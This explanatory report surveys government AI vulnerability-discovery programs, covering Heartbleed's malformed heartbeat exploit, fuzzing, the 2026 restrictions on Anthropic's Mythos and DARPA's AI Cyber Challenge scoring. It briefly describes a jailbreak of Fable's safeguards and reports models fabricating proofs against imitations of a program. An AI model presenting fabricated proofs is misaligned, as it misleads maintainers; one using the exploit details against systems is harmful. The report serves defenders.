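# Government programs for AI-driven vulnerability discovery and cyber defense

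## How AI finds and fixes software flaws, and what a defender needs

Several governments now build, buy or borrow AI systems to find and repair flaws in the software they depend on before attackers exploit them. In the United States, DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, has held a contest for such systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an AI security center, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) searches federal agencies' code for flaws. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse, collects reports of flaws, checks them and passes them to those who can fix them. The national laboratories also work on automated defense. Britain has tried commercial models on its own departments' code.

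General-purpose language models have made software flaws much easier to find. By April 2026, people with little expertise could find real flaws with simple prompts, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide from CNCF, the foundation behind Kubernetes and other open-source infrastructure software. Attackers can do the same. Access to the most capable models is restricted, however, and a government that wants one for defense cannot count on getting it.

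### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Heartbleed, a simple example that became public in April 2014, was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that many web servers use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL offered a "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same text back to show that the connection is still alive. A field in the message gives the length of the text. OpenSSL copied back as many bytes as the field specified, without checking that the message was that long.

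A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two for the length field, then the text, then at least sixteen bytes of padding, so a five-byte text makes a message of 24 bytes. An attacker sends those 24 bytes but sets the length field to 65,535, the largest number that fits into two bytes. The server copies 65,535 bytes, starting with the five real ones and continuing into adjacent memory, and sends them all to the attacker. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, an entry in the US standards institute's classification of software bugs, traces the leak to a missing check that 1 + 2 + length + 16 does not exceed the size of the message received.

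Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed. Until the maintainers had a fix ready, it was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability with no fix yet, usually because the maintainers do not know about it. A finder has to show that a flaw is real, and the best evidence is a *proof of vulnerability*, an input that makes the program fail in a way others can reproduce. For Heartbleed, the proof is the 24-byte message with the false length.

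The *patch*, a change to a program's code that removes a vulnerability, adds the comparison. The server now calculates that 1 + 2 + 65,535 + 16 is 65,554, which is more than 24, and drops the message. Testing a patch takes two steps, which *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes for automated systems. The first is to rebuild the program and replay the proof, and the second is to run the program's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works. The second step matters because a patch that breaks something else can pass the first. Switching off the heartbeat, for example, would stop the attack but also remove the feature. OpenSSL (2014) suggested this as a stopgap for users who could not upgrade immediately, and told everyone else to install version 1.0.1g.

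A server stayed exposed until its operator installed the new version, and attackers could learn from the announcement where to look. *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that AI now shortens the time between a flaw's publication and its first use in an attack.

### Three ways to search

*Static analysis* examines code without running it. For example, a tool can trace a number from the network packet it arrives in to the instruction that uses it to copy data, and report a possible flaw if the program doesn't check the number in between. Static analysis can cover a whole program quickly, but many of the flaws it reports can never occur when the program runs, so somebody has to sort through them.

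*Fuzzing* means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Crude fuzzers send random data and rarely get past a program's first checks. The fuzzer american fuzzy lop records which branches of the code each input reaches and makes new inputs from those that took a new path. Wheeler (2015), in *Heartbleed found with american fuzzy lop (afl) and Address Sanitizer (ASan)*, cites a run that started with the word "hello" and produced valid JPEG images. The OpenSSL bug Heartbleed is harder to detect because reading too much memory does not normally cause a crash. Address Sanitizer, a compiler option, turns most such errors into crashes. The security researcher Hanno Böck used both tools and a *fuzz target* (a small test program that feeds generated inputs to the code under test) to find Heartbleed again in six hours of computing. Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've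 been found*, stresses that the method required no knowledge of the bug's details, although he did know that OpenSSL had contained a bug worth finding.

*VulnLLM-R* (2025), a paper on a language model specialized for finding vulnerabilities, says that fuzzing produces no false positives but is inefficient. A crash is real evidence of a bug, but some bugs are useless to an attacker, so fuzzing can still turn up bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. CNCF's guide gives a similar example. If a program already requires full administrator rights to run, a report that it can take administrator actions doesn't describe a vulnerability.

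The newest method is to have a *language model* read code and reason about what it should do, which can reveal flaws that never cause a crash. In a 2026 British pilot, teams used frontier AI to search the public code of nine government organizations over a month. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes one flaw they found, in a repository that supports an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially structured comment on a proposed code change to run commands on the machine that handled the project's automated jobs. A fuzzer would not have detected this flaw because it causes no memory error, and finding it requires understanding who should be able to start those jobs.

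Models also produce convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. In a typical failure noted by CNCF, the model writes code that resembles the program, attacks its own imitation, and presents the result as proof. Such failures make it valuable to run a proof against the real program and to combine the methods. The entries in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge were *cyber reasoning systems*, software that finds vulnerabilities, proves them and writes repairs without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of these entries, describes how the combination works. The model writes small scripts that generate promising inputs, the fuzzer mutates those inputs, and the fuzzer's results give the model material to work from. Even a failed attempt at a proof can serve as a starting point for the fuzzer.

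### Where the work piles up

CNCF's guide divides the work into four stages: scanning, sorting the reports, writing and releasing fixes, and installing them. Clearing a backlog at one stage moves it to the next. By the spring of 2026, many projects had stalled at sorting reports, and Kubernetes, which had better procedures than most, was starting to stall at writing and releasing fixes.

The best figures on this come from a company with an interest in them. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software:

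| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they reviewed, but that high rate cannot be applied to the roughly 31,000 candidates they had not reviewed. The confirmed share also includes duplicates of known bugs and flaws that maintainers will probably decline to fix. The lower rows are more informative. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of that gap is delay, since maintainers have had little time to patch flaws reported in October. But Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, a progress report on the same effort, attributes the bottleneck to the human capacity to sort,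 report and repair flaws, and a company that sells vulnerability discovery has little reason to invent that limit. A flaw counts as patched once maintainers release a fix, before anyone has installed it, so software in use may still be vulnerable.

More bug hunting can even do harm. The curl project, which maintains a tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports swamped its reviewers, as Chin and colleagues recount. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video library, objected that Google reported real bugs without supplying patches. Fixes also create work for everyone who runs the software. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects a "patch wave", Computer Weekly reports, in which organizations will have to install a rush of updates across all their systems.

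### Five things a defender needs

To find flaws and make a system safer, a defender needs a capable model, a harness, access to the code or system, computing power, and people who can repair the flaws and install the fixes.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A private company usually sells access to it as a service, so customers send their text to the company's machines and receive the answer back. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so users can run it on their own machines. A *government-hosted model*, commercial or open-weight, runs on computers that a government controls.

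It is not yet clear how capable the model must be. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many frontier and near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the system around them is well designed. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports a stronger claim from Australia's signals intelligence agency, which says that cheap open-weight models can reproduce many of the discoveries of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at this work. Reproducing a discovery is weaker evidence of a model's ability than making it first, because a researcher who knows where a flaw lies can point a small model at the right file, while a defender with millions of lines to search has no such help.

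The *harness* is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and checks. One British team passed each repository through six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the model their output as leads. The Centre judged that this structure mattered more than the choice of model, though the best findings still depended heavily on human experts.

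Source code is easiest to access when the government owns it. The British pilot used only code that departments had already published, so they could send it to an outside vendor with little extra review. A second phase is to cover closed code. Access is harder for commercial products because the supplier holds the source. A government that uses such a product must either persuade the supplier to find and fix the flaws or study the compiled program itself.

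Computing costs include processor time for fuzzers and fees for AI models, which vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word. The British teams spent £13,000 on tokens for 407 findings, or about £32 each. That is cheap, though the count includes weaknesses that departments already knew about and the sum excludes staff time. Fully automated systems can cost far more. Without budget controls, a single system can cost $1,000 an hour, according to a figure Chin and colleagues cite. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, an analysis for the Center for a New American Security, worries that a defender has to pay to search everything, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising spot. Falling prices make both searches cheaper but don't remove this imbalance.

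Of everything a defender needs, skilled staff take the longest to obtain, even with funding. NCSC New Zealand advises that staff who know the system should guide the model and check its results, and that an organization benefits from AI discovery only if it can already handle the flaws it learns of. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles for defenders, along with cost and the difficulty of fitting new tools to old systems.

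Judging a government program means asking who supplies each of the five things a defender needs. In the British pilot, private vendors supplied the models and computing, while public bodies built the harnesses, provided access to the code and made the repairs. Without the vendors, the teams would still have had good harnesses, but only conventional scanners to run in them.

### Four ways to lack a frontier model

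A company that fears misuse may offer a model only to customers it selects. CNCF warns open-source maintainers that some of them will ask for such models and not get them. A government has more influence with the company than a volunteer maintainer does, but the company still decides who gets access.

A government may also bar the vendor itself, for example over a security concern or a dispute about terms of use. It can still use other vendors' models, and it can reverse its decision.

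Another state's export rules can cut off a defender's access to a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, for just under three weeks, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* points out that the parameters stay on servers in the United States and only access crosses the border. This makes such a rule effective, because a ministry abroad that relies on the service has no copy to use after a cutoff. Open-weight models have so far escaped such limits, because nobody can recall a file that people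 worldwide have already downloaded.

The remaining obstacle is technical. Governments do their most sensitive work on *air-gapped networks*, which have no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks. A program inside one cannot reach an outside AI service, even if the vendor and the law would allow it. The model has to run on hardware inside the network, so it must be an open-weight model or one whose vendor agrees to hand over a copy. Connected networks can have a milder version of this problem. NCSC New Zealand cautions that an outside AI service may send an organization's source code to the vendor, which policy or law may forbid.

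A government without a frontier model may still have to defend its infrastructure or a state AI project, meaning its own effort to train or run advanced AI. Whether its own programs can make up for the missing model depends largely on which of the five needs is scarcest. If repair is what holds defenders back, as Anthropic's counts suggest, a state could recover much of the loss with weaker models, sound harnesses and more engineers. Those would help much less if the restricted models find serious flaws that nothing else finds and an attacker has access to one of those models.

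## Restricted access to frontier models: the case of Claude Mythos in 2026

In 2026, governments faced three of these four obstacles with a single family of models. Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos, the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products from its own systems, and the Commerce Department cut off foreign users and, for a time, all other users.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

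Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Anthropic did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws.

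No government was among the launch partners. However, Anthropic briefed senior U.S. officials at several agencies before the release and later gave government partners access, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The court also cites news reports from around mid-April that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

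Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and said that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of FFmpeg code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Mythos Preview also turned 72.4 percent of the vulnerabilities it identified into working attacks,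 which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do.

Anthropic reported these results itself, but outsiders have partly confirmed them. Maintainers patched the flaws in all three examples, and security firms have since confirmed most of the candidate flaws they reviewed from Anthropic's models. This does not show that only Mythos could have found the flaws.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations. If repair is the bottleneck, the donations look too small relative to the credits. Once the credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced. That price is a small obstacle for a government with a budget, but Anthropic's control over who could buy access was a larger one.

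### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic had been in open conflict with the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) for more than a month when Mythos Preview appeared. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and in July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses".

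Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth objected on grounds of control, saying at a meeting on February 24, 2026 that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, since the first would treat the company as a security risk and the second as essential to national security.

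Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations of March 3 were narrower, excluding Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work on those systems. The department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove the products.

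Civilian agencies acted on the president's order within days. The Treasury removed Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told staff to set up firewall blocks. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause all agency-funded work that used Anthropic models. A defensive program built on Claude at one of these agencies could have lost access to the model over a weekend.

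Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. Anthropic (2026) explained the distinction in its appeal brief, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the appeals case up to mid-November.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
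| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation of a product by "any person", as the majority read it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation for the time being | April 8: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
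| Latest known position | No longer in force; observers expected the government to appeal | In force; Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case |

The technical argument in these cases matters to any government that wants to host a commercial model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. In San Francisco, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that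 it could not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The appeals court in Washington also considered future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not use systems "trapped in amber", the majority wrote, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law behind this designation as not requiring a bad motive. The judges also thought that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts such as sabotage, and warned that any company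 that replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat.

The two rulings can both stand because the laws define the risk differently, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. In practice, the result is close to what MeriTalk, a government technology news site, described in April. The Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work, but civilian agencies may use it, and so may contractors in their other business. This may change. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

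On May 19, the Pentagon's lawyers defended in court the designation that had barred Anthropic as a vendor. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the administration was also looking for a way to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, against cyber threats. The NSA, one of the model's reported early users, is itself part of the Defense Department.

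### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers to give the government access to such models. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

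The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The decision is based on a classified process for measuring a model's cyber abilities. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer has little way to challenge the result, because the record is secret and the order does not define a standard. Some of this testing predates the order. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release.

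Developers don't have to take part, and the order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or clearance for new models. The order doesn't give agencies the right to keep using a model after the 30 days, and limits on use and disclosure during early access might rule out everyday defensive work. CISA must "facilitate access" to covered models, where appropriate, for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks, but it still needs a vendor willing to provide that access. The order also called for a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, and asked officials to look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection.

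It is less clear whether "voluntary" means much to federal vendors and bidders, a doubt raised by the technology publication TechTarget (2026). Anthropic had lost federal customers within days of refusing a contract term, and other vendors could conclude that they risked the same by refusing. The order eases the US government's problem of a company choosing its customers, because it can give officials access before everyone else. It does nothing for other governments, which may wait longer if Washington helps decide who gets access next.

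### Eighteen days in June

Ten days after the order, the government used a different legal power to restrict two models. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive covering Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5, a publicly available model with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access, including its own employees, whether inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive did not legally contradict the executive order, because the order's disclaimer applies only to its own section on frontier models and the order leaves agencies' existing powers, including export controls, unchanged.

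The letter did not detail the security concern, so the public account of the reasons comes mostly from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government may have had better evidence than it shared. But if Anthropic's description is accurate, the request that concerned officials is one that defenders make routinely. Restricting hacking capabilities to stop attackers will also restrict defenders unless someone can tell the two groups apart.

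American users regained access first. According to Reddie (2026) in Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement on June 26 for a list of trusted partners, which reportedly included major US companies and government agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had first added more safeguards.

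Eighteen days without a tool is a long time during an attack, even if it is short for a search of a large codebase. Older models stayed online, including Claude Opus 4.8, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted, so customers lost some capability but not all of it. Switching to another American company was not a sure solution, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Chatham House called the administration's approach volatile. For a foreign ministry, that volatility may be worse than a steady ban, which it can plan around, because relying on a model that could be withdrawn suddenly still requires keeping a substitute ready.

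### Access by application

Since the summer, Anthropic has gone back to choosing its customers, through a more formal procedure. On October 6 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access and get models that refuse fewer security tasks. Members of Project Glasswing moved to the level called Specialized Access. Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

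For a government defender, the two models differ in which requests they will carry out. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered this kind of limit in 2025, when an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to resolve the problem, but a ministry with weaker ties to the company might wait longer. Agencies also have to consider data retention. In June Anthropic required that it keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, which means an agency that sent Fable its source code for inspection would leave a copy with the company for that period.

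### Where an in-house program could help

If a vendor denies a government access to a model, an in-house program can replace part of what the government loses. The April scores on CyberGym give a rough idea of that loss. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent, and Opus 4.6, which a customer without Mythos Preview could still buy, scored 66.6 percent. A good harness and expert staff might make up some of the difference, but they would have a harder time replacing Mythos's ability to build attacks from the flaws it found, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. Defenders don't need a working attack to fix a bug, but having one helps them decide which bugs to fix first.

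When a government bars a vendor, building tools in-house helps only if their components come from other suppliers. The nuclear security agency's paused projects show that a ban on one supplier can disrupt work that a government may consider its own. A harness that can run several models offers better protection. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-June, three and a half months after the break, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. This suggests that many uses can continue after a change of model. However, the Pentagon had an interest in showing that it could switch, and the figure covers all kinds of work, much of it presumably easier to move than vulnerability discovery.

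Export rules are the strongest reason for a government to run its own program, at least outside the United States. The Commerce Department can restrict a foreign ministry's access to an American model regardless of the ministry's contract with the vendor, so the ministry needs a model whose parameters it already holds and the hardware to run it. A state that is training its own advanced AI has more reason to prepare, because the US government may regard it as a rival.

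None of these episodes involved an air-gapped network, but the court record on Claude Gov is relevant to such networks. If a vendor hands over a copy that it can neither reach nor switch off, a government can technically keep running it inside a closed network through a dispute or a cutoff. Having the copy would not guarantee updates, however, and a copy of Mythos Preview from April would have been three versions behind by November.

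## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: rules, scoring and results

DARPA had paid for several harnesses that can switch between models before the disputes over Mythos began. In its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which ran from 2023 to 2025, the agency asked teams to build cyber reasoning systems for open-source software. To collect their prizes, finalists had to publish their systems under an open-source license, so any government can now download them.

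### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to seven finalists

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. More than 100 teams entered, and seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, where they attacked one another's programs while repairing their own. The final had 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, according to the archive of DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won (DARPA, 2016). Communications of the ACM reported that the contest had a budget of $55 million and offered nearly $4 million in prizes.

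The 2016 systems had no language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won AIxCC, reports that they used techniques such as fuzzing and symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for the values that lead to a given line of code. The final took place on an air-gapped network that DARPA built for it. A government could therefore already automate discovery and repair without any outside service in 2016, but only for simplified programs on a stripped-down operating system.

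AIxCC moved to real software and added AI models. It launched in August 2023 with $18.5 million in prizes and technology from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023). ARPA-H, the US health department's research agency, joined in March 2024. It committed $20 million for prizes and for bringing the systems into use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*.

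The prize money grew to $29.5 million. The seven finalists received $2 million each after the semifinal, and the top three shared $8.5 million after the final. The remaining $7 million would match seven early awards to small businesses if each was $1 million, the amount the security company Trail of Bits received. lkmidas (2025), a contestant, dates those awards to March 2024.

Forty-two teams entered the semifinal, which ended at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024. Their systems searched five programs, including the Linux kernel and the web server Nginx, in which the organizers had planted 59 flaws. Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* explains that each system had four hours, three cloud machines and $100 of model credits for each program. Together the systems found 22 of the flaws and patched 15. DARPA (2024) reported that they also found a real bug in SQLite3, a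 widely used database engine.

In the semifinal, a team could score with a patch only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. Zhang and colleagues consider this rule a weakness because it hurt systems that were good at repairing flaws but bad at finding them. In the final, teams could score with a patch alone.

### The final round

The scored round opened on June 26, 2025, after three unscored rehearsals, and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA cut off the teams' access to their cloud accounts when the round began, so nobody could restart a crashed system or correct a setting. Online, the systems could reach only the organizers' servers, approved commercial models and the files they needed to build the software. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on Microsoft's cloud and $50,000 on models, and no team used up either budget.

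The systems worked on 53 "challenge projects", each a version of an open-source program. Five didn't count toward the score because they came without fuzz targets and served as research. The other 48 came from 24 programs, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest program, the image-metadata library libexif, had 16,000 lines, and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million. In 16 of the scored projects, the systems had to search the whole program. In the other 32, they received a proposed change to the code and had to find the flaws it introduced or exposed. The systems also had to judge 13 static-analysis reports sent by the organizers, eight correct and five false.

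A flaw counted for scoring only if an input could trigger a crash through one of the supplied fuzz targets. Added checks made some other flaws, such as command injection, cause crashes too. The flaw that the British pilot found in a project's automated jobs would have scored nothing.

### Scoring, with a worked example

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four kinds of submission:

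| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle linking findings about one flaw | up to 7 | up to 5 |

A bundle with a proof and a patch earns half their combined points, plus 3 if it also includes the matching report. A wrong bundle loses points. Points for the other three kinds of submission are multiplied by 0.5 + (time left) ÷ (2 × total time), so they fall steadily as time passes. For verdicts, the clock starts when the organizers send the report.

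The scoring formula then multiplies the points for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. The multiplier is 0.9375 at 50 percent accuracy and 0.8704 at 40 percent, which gives the losses of about 6 and 13 percent that Zhang and colleagues report.

Suppose a challenge lasts 12 hours and a system submits a working proof after three hours. Nine hours remain, so the time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875 and the proof earns 1.75 points. A correct patch after six hours earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds half of their combined 6.25 points, or 3.125, for a total of 9.375. All three submissions are accurate, so the multiplier is 1 and the total doesn't change.

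If the system had also sent three proofs that failed to reproduce a crash, half of its six submissions would be accurate, and its score would fall only to 8.79. With nine failed proofs instead of three, it would still score 6.41. A bad patch lowers the score far more. If the patch does not stop the crash, it earns nothing, and the bundle subtracts 0.875 points, half the value of the proof. Only one of the three submissions is then accurate, so the multiplier is 0.802 and the final score is 0.70.

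The rules also required a patch to pass the software's functional tests and block every known input that triggered the flaw, including those from rival teams and the organizers. DARPA banned crude fixes, such as eliminating a memory error by removing every instruction that frees memory. It also barred teams from comparing the code with the public original to find what the organizers had changed.

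The accuracy penalty was lenient by the standards of real maintainers. A system kept 94 percent of its points even if half its submissions were wrong, whereas curl's maintainers closed their bug bounty because of bad reports. Submitting more valid proofs of the same flaw did not reduce accuracy, but only the last one counted, and it scored less because it came later.

### What the systems found and patched

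DARPA first announced that the finalists had found 77 percent of the planted flaws and patched 61 percent. These figures appear in program manager Carney's August 2025 slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and in early press coverage. DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63, which raised both percentages, though the number of flaws found and the number patched stayed the same.

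| | Semifinal | Final, as announced | Final, as corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 70 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (77%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (61%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% | 80% |

The editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) does not explain what happened to the other seven. Zhang and colleagues, who had the contest's database, also count 63 vulnerabilities in the 48 scored projects. The older total still appears in some places, including DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast from late September. DARPA's corrected article also contains a smaller mistake. It says that teams patched 68 percent of the vulnerabilities they identified, but they patched 80 percent of those and 68 percent of all 63.

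The teams improved after the semifinal mostly by finding more flaws. Some of the improvement must be due to better systems and models, but the teams also had far more time and money, and the programs were different. The average time to patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes.

The totals also combine the results of seven systems, so a government using only one should expect fewer vulnerabilities found and patched. Trail of Bits, which came second, found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19 (Trail of Bits, 2025). Team Atlanta, the winner, had 43 proofs of vulnerability and 31 patches accepted, though these counts may include real flaws as well as planted ones.

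The real flaws are better evidence of practical value because nobody had planted them. In August 2025, DARPA reported that the systems had found 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java, and had patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws. Maintainers had independently found and patched one of the C flaws, in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems. Zhang and colleagues (2026) count 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched by the systems. The increase is probably due to checking after the contest, though neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues say so.

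A third, still higher count comes from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, which reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 real issues from the contest. Projects had already fixed some of them, and Google's fuzzing service for open-source software had already found another that was still unfixed. Not all the issues mattered for security, and some fell outside what a project considers a vulnerability. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Office documents, tells users to expect any kind of exception when the library processes a file, so its maintainers learn nothing new from a report that a file causes one.

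### What the $152 figure measures

DARPA said the systems cost about $152 "per competition task" and compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. On its podcast, the agency called the same figure the cost "per successful task". Carney's slides define a success as a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle, so one repaired flaw could count as three or more successes.

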